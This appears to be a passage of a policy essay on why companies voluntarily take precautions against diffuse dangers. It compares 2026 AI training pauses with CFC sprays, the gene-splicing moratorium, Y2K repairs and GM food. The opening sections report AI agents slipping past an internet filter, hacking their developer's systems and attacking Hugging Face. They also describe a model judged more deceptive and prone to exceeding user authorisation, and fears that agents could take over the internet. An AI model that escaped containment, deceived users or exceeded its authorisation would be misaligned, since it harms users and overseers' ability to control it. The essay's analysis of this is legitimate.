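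The barriers added after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other weaknesses.

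The second pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's frontier training now has no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

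The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI continued much of its other research during the first. That was enough time to repair barriers and add monitoring, but far too little to solve the problem Hubinger described of controlling a system more capable than the people in charge of it.

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within what users had authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI lost one model and perhaps about a month of sales.

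### How voluntary the pauses were

No regulator is known to have ordered any of this, so the pauses count as unprompted private precautions. But OpenAI had already limited its own choices to some extent. Its main set of safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, commits it to adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if it never releases the model. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached that level, continuing without better safeguards would have broken a public promise.

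Breaking the promise might also have had legal consequences. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI covers its duties under Californian and European law in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says its Preparedness Framework goes beyond current law in places. But the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI that summer for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that ignores its published safety rules could be accused of deceiving its customers. Since August 2, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers and restrict sales of their models.

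In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt the development of the most advanced models, but their lawsuit came too late to explain the pauses. Possible lawsuits from companies that the developer's agents had hacked may have mattered more. The developer's planned share sale may have too, since investors might pay less for a company that keeps losing control of its products.

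OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop. The company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its agents broke into parts of its own research systems on their way to Hugging Face. An agent that can do that might also steal or damage the company's most valuable models. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have annoyed customers too, since few people want to give their files to an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. Like the banks that restricted their agents, OpenAI was protecting itself, and the public also benefited.

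Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. A few days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue and pointed to a 186-page report on its risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, and it did pause some tests after its own models broke out that summer. Still, OpenAI, whose agents had caused the most trouble, cut back the most. This fits a developer responding to harm it might suffer itself better than one responding to a danger the whole industry shares.

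### Why a developer hesitates to stop alone

A company that holds back for a year or more loses much more than one that pauses for two weeks. Suppose two developers are competing for profits of $100 billion. If both race or both hold back, each gets $50 billion. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and its rival gets $20 billion.

Racing also makes a catastrophe more likely. Say the chance is 10% if both race, 8% if one does and 2% if neither does, and that a catastrophe would cost each company $200 billion. If both race, each can then expect:

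50 − 0.10 × 200 = 30

The other results, also in billions of dollars, are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 46, B 46 | A 4, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 4 | A 30, B 30 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get $30 billion each, although they could have had $46 billion each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios sees in the industry. The table omits the harm to everyone else, and including it would make racing look far worse for society.

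A developer's own fear can change the result, but only if the fear is great enough. If a catastrophe would cost each company $1 trillion, perhaps because its owners count their own lives, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 30, B 30 | A −60, B 0 |
| A races | A 0, B −60 | A −50, B −50 |

Now A should hold back if B does, but still race if B races. With these profits and probabilities, this is true whenever the cost is between $500 billion and $1.5 trillion. The cost would have to exceed $1.5 trillion for a company to hold back no matter what its rival did.

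Anthropic's stated policy looks like the one that makes sense in the second table. The company has dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In a statement that Lawfare quotes, it now says it expects to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably do so too. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and he currently believes that AI can be built safely.

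OpenAI's rules also let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to acknowledge this publicly and to remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry takes them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on what others do. So none of the three companies has firmly promised to hold back for long while its rivals press ahead.

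An unconditional promise could be worse than one with these escape clauses if the most careful company kept it and lost the lead to the least careful. But when every company waits for the others, a conditional promise has no effect until somebody can check what they are all doing. The biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, by contrast, could agree to do it together.

An agreement among AI developers might also be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because this usually raises prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation between companies could prevent a race to the bottom, but that fear of antitrust investigations discourages it. Lawfare's contributor considers a joint pause the most severe case of this problem. It is uncertain how a court would rule on one, but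 lawyers' doubts may be enough to stop a company that was already reluctant.

OpenAI has since begun to propose shared limits. In September it promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support". In November, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words, so a lower number means a better model. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going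 further.

A shared measure could help in the situation shown in the second table, where each company needs to know that the other is holding back. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what evidence would satisfy it. Companies can easily agree to a limit before anyone has said whether they are near it.

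### Amodei's case for a law

A government can change the payoffs directly. Suppose it imposes a $30 billion fine on any company that races. In the first table, racing alone then brings $34 billion instead of $64 billion, which is less than a company gets when both hold back. If the rival races, racing too brings nothing, while holding back still brings $4 billion. Both companies therefore hold back. Neither pays the fine, and each ends up $16 billion better off than when both raced without it.

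Amodei called for a slower pace a few days after Coxon resigned, but he gives other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

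He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models lie, cheat and hack well enough for researchers to study how they do it. He argues that another year or two of research before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, which he thought would need government support for legal reasons. The third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic thus committed on its own to the step that helps others check its behaviour, but not to the step that would hurt it most if its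 rivals did not join in.

In November Amodei proposed a US law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can build better AI, and government power over the pace of the most dangerous training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he believes that AI's benefits are too great to give up and that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

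Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic does have something to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Unlike many who allege regulatory capture, Karpf wants more regulation, but he doesn't want AI executives to design it.

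The charge is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. If risk assessments and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would be trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion but could be ruinous for one with revenue of $100 million. The requirement would therefore protect the leaders from newcomers unless the law exempted small firms. But a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would mostly slow the leaders and give their competitors time to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it. Amodei's motives also can't settle whether the law would make AI safer, because a rule can both enrich Anthropic and reduce the danger.

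Anthropic has already adopted a version of the waiting period, which lasts 14 days according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If the two rules are otherwise similar, Anthropic is willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time that Amodei would like the law to require of everyone.

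## Earlier cases of voluntary restraint toward diffuse dangers

In 1975, before any federal law required it, American companies began making spray cans without a gas that chemists suspected of thinning the ozone layer. The harm was decades away, nobody had measured it, and no company or customer could prevent it alone. Self-interest gives people little reason to act against a diffuse danger like this, which is spread over many people and has no identifiable victim or moment of exposure. Yet biologists, computer users and European shoppers have also taken precautions against dangers that were uncertain or hard to see. All four cases are well known because people held back, so they can help explain what made restraint possible but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

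### Aerosol sprays

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used to propel hairspray and deodorant from spray cans. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine, which breaks down ozone. Ozone blocks almost all of the most harmful ultraviolet light. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, the National Academy of Sciences' best estimate in 1976 was that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. Past releases had probably destroyed 0.5%, too little to detect because ozone levels naturally vary by 5% in either direction.

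*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline of the move away from CFC sprays. Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of the sprays in September 1974. The following February, an episode of the popular sitcom *All in the Family* warned that CFCs would "destroy the ozone layer and kill us all". In June 1975 SC Johnson, then usually called Johnson Wax, announced that it would stop using CFCs. It was the United States' fifth-largest maker of sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Bristol Myers, Mennen and Sherwin Williams followed in July.

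Federal regulators were slower. That July the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) voted 3–2 against a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down a similar petition. The two agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency didn't announce a phase-out until the autumn of 1976, and companies could keep making CFCs for most sprays until October 15, 1978. But the companies that moved early were already under some political pressure. Oregon passed its own ban the month SC Johnson made its announcement, and a federal task force had just called CFCs a legitimate cause for concern.

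Sprays released 511 million pounds of these gases in the United States in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). The second number probably came from manufacturers, who had reported that their sales of CFCs for sprays fell by 40% in three years, according to Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the FDA's environmental study of the ban. A 40% fall from 511 million pounds leaves about 307 million. The 1977 figure and the 40% fall are therefore a single piece of evidence from the industry.

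Hoffmann and Klauder attribute the fall to public concern and a 1977 advertising campaign in which the industry promoted other kinds of spray. By then everyone knew a ban was coming, so some of the fall was probably preparation for it. The 1975 drop is better evidence of voluntary action. American production of the two main CFCs fell by about 20% that year after a long period of growth, although a recession may have contributed.

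American shoppers may have cut back on aerosol sprays less than people often suppose. Sunstein (2008) writes that they reduced their demand by more than half. But the CPSC put sales at 2.4 billion cans a year in 1977, and The Press' *Aerosol Sprays* (1975) reported a campaign group's figure of 3 billion two years earlier. If both figures are right, sales fell by only a fifth. Much of the reduction in CFC use came from manufacturers replacing CFCs with other gases. The EPA said in 1978 that customers might not notice any difference in their favourite sprays.

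The private test can't explain giving up sprays as a precaution against skin cancer. In 1973, American sprays released roughly 7 pounds of CFCs per household, and worldwide emissions from all uses were about 1.73 billion pounds. A household that gave up sprays would have cut the total by about one part in 250 million.

Price helps explain the shift away from CFC aerosols. CPSC reported that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. According to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, propane and isobutane were cheaper and saved the company millions, although it had no substitute in some markets. Those gases burn easily, however, and hand pumps give a coarser spray. A customer who bought ten cans a year got a slightly worse product but saved a dollar or two, so even a slight worry about the ozone layer could be enough to make them switch.

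The early restraint came from companies that could buy something other than CFCs. The companies that made CFCs had much more to lose, and they resisted. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the world's largest producer, asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science. DuPont warned that industries using CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. Meanwhile, its customers' decisions put as much as a quarter of its CFC business at risk.

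Andersen and colleagues overstate the success of the boycott of CFC sprays when they write that it put replacements in place before governments acted. Some brands had switched by then, but American sprays still released about three-fifths as much CFC in 1977 as in 1973, and it took a ban to remove most of the rest. During the pandemic in 2020, by contrast, voluntary distancing accounted for almost nine-tenths of the fall in visits to businesses.

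### The pause in gene-splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, usually inside a bacterium that would then copy it. Some of them feared what might happen if a bacterium that lived in the human gut carried DNA from a virus that causes tumours. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gathered a small group at MIT to discuss the danger. They published an open letter in July asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risk.

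The request was narrow. Time's *Doomsday* says it covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium. (Nobody could have ruled out a secret experiment, but scientists get little credit for work they can't publish.)

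The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists from several countries. They replaced the pause, which had lasted about seven months, with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger increased. For riskier work, scientists would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and they agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, issued similar rules.

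Several things made the request easier to follow. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. They depended on public funders and journals, which could punish anyone who ignored the request. An accident would have endangered the laboratory's own staff first. Biologists who complied had to postpone only some of their work, because other experiments could continue and the conference was only months away.

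The scientists who paused gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar conference did give something up. The AI researcher Katja Grace points out in a case study of the episode that the technology was only a few years old and advancing quickly, so a scientist who delayed could lose the chance to be first. But hardly anyone was selling products made with it yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and the first big gene-splicing company, Genentech, started in 1976. If Berg's letter calling for the pause had come five years later, he would have had to persuade investors too.

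Time compares the moratorium with an earlier attempt in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The field was tiny and had no products to sell, but one team's refusal was enough to end the restraint. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the Americans who had been holding back their own results then published too.

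### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1935 would correctly get 99 − 35 = 64. In 2000 it would get 00 − 35 = −35, and might cancel the person's pension or stop working. Programmers knew how to fix this, though the work was tedious. They could store the year in four digits, or tell the computer to read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029.

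In November 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, with the federal government paying less than a tenth. Most of the rest came from companies repairing their own systems.

The harm from the Y2K bug was uncertain, but for a company it was much less diffuse than ozone loss. If a $2 million repair removed a 20% chance of losing $30 million, it saved the company that paid for it $6 million in expected losses. No company could free ride, because a competitor's repairs didn't fix its own payroll system. Everyone also knew when the bug would strike, whereas with most dangers a manager can put off spending for another year and will probably get away with it.

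Companies also depended on each other, much like the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model. A factory with perfect software could still run out of parts if its supplier's computers failed. Large firms therefore sent their suppliers questionnaires and sometimes threatened to buy elsewhere.

Governments and auditors also pushed companies to fix the Y2K bug. From August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission expected listed companies to tell investors how ready they were, what the repairs would cost and what could go wrong. Bank supervisors told American banks to finish work on their most important systems by June 30, 1999, and checked their progress. A law passed in October 1998 gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they told each other about the bug. Auditors had reason to ask about it because they have to consider whether a client can stay in business. Companies did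 much of the work under this pressure, so it is impossible to say how much they would have spent without it.

The year 2000 began with only minor computer failures. In his essay on sleepwalk bias, Schubert credits the repairs, but the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the work had been unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had prepared far less also had little trouble. They may have benefited from software that others had already repaired, or depended less on computers. But if Quiggin is right, a deadline and official pressure can lead people to take too many precautions.

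### Genetically modified food in Europe

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled as GM and held more than cans of ordinary purée for the same price. The GM purée sold well at first.

Over the next three years the mood changed. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe, so people no longer put much trust in official promises about food. American GM soya began arriving that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya and intended for thousands of processed foods. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged his experiments too flawed to support that conclusion.

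In March 1998, the frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would take genetically modified (GM) ingredients out of its own-brand products. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé made similar promises in the spring of 1999. That June, five European governments declared that they would block approvals of new GM crops until stricter rules were in place. The resulting freeze on approvals lasted until 2004.

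Supermarkets acted before the freeze but after some regulation had begun. Austria had banned one kind of GM maize in 1997, and from September 1998 European law required labels on many foods containing GM soya or maize. The labels made it easier for shoppers to avoid GM food and gave companies a reason to change their recipes rather than use a label that frightened people.

A worried minority of customers can be enough to make a supermarket drop GM ingredients. A chain with sales of £1 billion and a profit of 5p on each pound would lose £2 million in profit if 4% of its custom went to a rival over the issue. It should therefore be willing to pay up to £2 million extra for ordinary soya, even if the other 96% of customers don't care. Those customers had little reason to object to the switch, since the modified soya helped farmers control weeds but was no tastier or more nutritious.

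The danger from genetically modified (GM) foods may not have existed. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Opponents also object to the effects of weedkillers on wildlife and to the power of seed companies, but many shoppers in 1999 feared for their own health. Like the Americans who overestimated their chance of catching Covid-19 at a grocery store, they responded to the danger they perceived.

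### Where people did not hold back

CFCs also cooled refrigerators and cars and formed the bubbles in insulating foam. These uses had no cheap replacement, and little restraint followed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont had identified alternatives by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the threat of further regulation faded. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in CFC use in sprays.

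Europeans did not follow the American example, even for sprays. Most European governments rejected a ban in the 1970s, and producers there kept selling CFCs for aerosols. The European aerosol trade body, FEA (2016), says the industry gave up CFCs voluntarily, but dates this to 1989, two years after countries agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol.

DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and strict American rules seemed likely. The replacements would sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, and DuPont expected to make more money on them than its rivals could. But customers would pay that price only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for such alliances between environmentalists and companies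 that stand to gain from regulation.

Climate change drew even less restraint. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares it with ozone loss and finds that American companies led the search for CFC substitutes but fought limits on greenhouse gases. Between 1990 and 2004, American emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell almost to zero while greenhouse gas emissions grew rapidly. He attributes the difference mainly to cost. The United States expected to gain from protecting the ozone layer even if it acted alone, whereas influential studies suggested that the Kyoto agreement would cost it far more than it gained. Sunstein is explaining the choices of governments, but the same reasoning applies to individuals. A driver in 1995 could switch deodorants for a few cents but had no affordable way to stop burning petrol.

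### How AI compares

The table's first five rows list the conditions that made precaution likely in 2020. The last column covers AI developers halting their most advanced work for a year or more, the step that would most reduce the danger at its source.

| | CFC sprays | Gene-splicing | Year 2000 bug | GM food | Long pause in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk seems personal | Partly | Yes, for laboratory staff | Yes | Yes, rightly or not | Partly |
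| People know what to do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It works for whoever does it | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes, if the food was harmful | Only if rivals stop too |
| Cost is bearable | Yes, often a saving | Yes, some months' delay | Yes, though large | Yes | No |
| Others are acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Cheap substitute | Yes | Other experiments | Repaired software | Yes | None |
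| Who had to act | Dozens of brands | A small field | Nearly every large organisation | A few large chains | A handful of developers |
| Benefit given up | A finer spray | Being first | None | Almost none | Possibly billions of dollars |

The switch away from CFC sprays is the closest thing to a test of whether people voluntarily take precautions against diffuse dangers. Companies and customers switched on a large scale, though switching did nothing measurable for the person who switched, so people do sometimes take such precautions. But giving up CFC sprays was nearly free. Where replacing CFCs was expensive, as with refrigerators, people waited for a treaty.

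AI has no equivalent of isobutane, a CFC replacement that does the same job for less money without the danger. The customers who left ChatGPT for Claude in early 2026 switched to another company that is also trying to build superintelligence. A safer way of training AI that also made it cheaper or more useful would probably spread without a law. OpenAI's new monitoring raises costs, unlike isobutane, but by far less than the other kind of CFC replacement, which raised them fivefold.

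The small number of leading developers looks more encouraging. If each of 20 laboratories has a 1% chance of breaking a moratorium, the chance that all of them keep it is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

With only five developers, but a 30% chance that each gives in to the temptation of a huge market, it is:

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Both figures assume that the decisions are independent. In practice, when one party defects, the others are tempted to follow, as the physicists found in 1939. Small numbers therefore help only when the temptation is weak. The United States had just five producers of bulk CFCs, but that did not lead DuPont to stop selling them for sprays. It did make the ban easier to enforce, because regulators could stop the gas at a few factories instead of inspecting homes. Having few AI developers may likewise help a government regulate AI more than it helps the developers restrain themselves.

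AI differs most from the four cases in how much people would have to give up. Shoppers lost nothing they valued when GM soya disappeared from their biscuits, but office workers who use a chatbot every day would notice its absence the same day. The difference is even greater for developers. Biologists gave up certain experiments for seven months when gene-splicing had almost no market, while OpenAI's two partial pauses, in a business worth many billions, totalled about 25 days.

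Large buyers might still do for AI what supermarkets did for food, since a few banks or phone makers choose models on behalf of millions of people. They could demand better evidence of safety and buy from whichever developer provided it. But Tesco could buy ordinary soya from farmers who had never planted the modified kind, whereas the companies selling leading AI models are all in the race that creates the risks.

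Defending against AI-assisted hackers is more like repairing the year 2000 bug, because companies do it to protect themselves. But hackers' attacks have no fixed date like January 1, 2000, so a manager who postpones a security update may suffer no harm for years. Governments can partly make up for this by setting deadlines, as American bank supervisors did in the 1990s.
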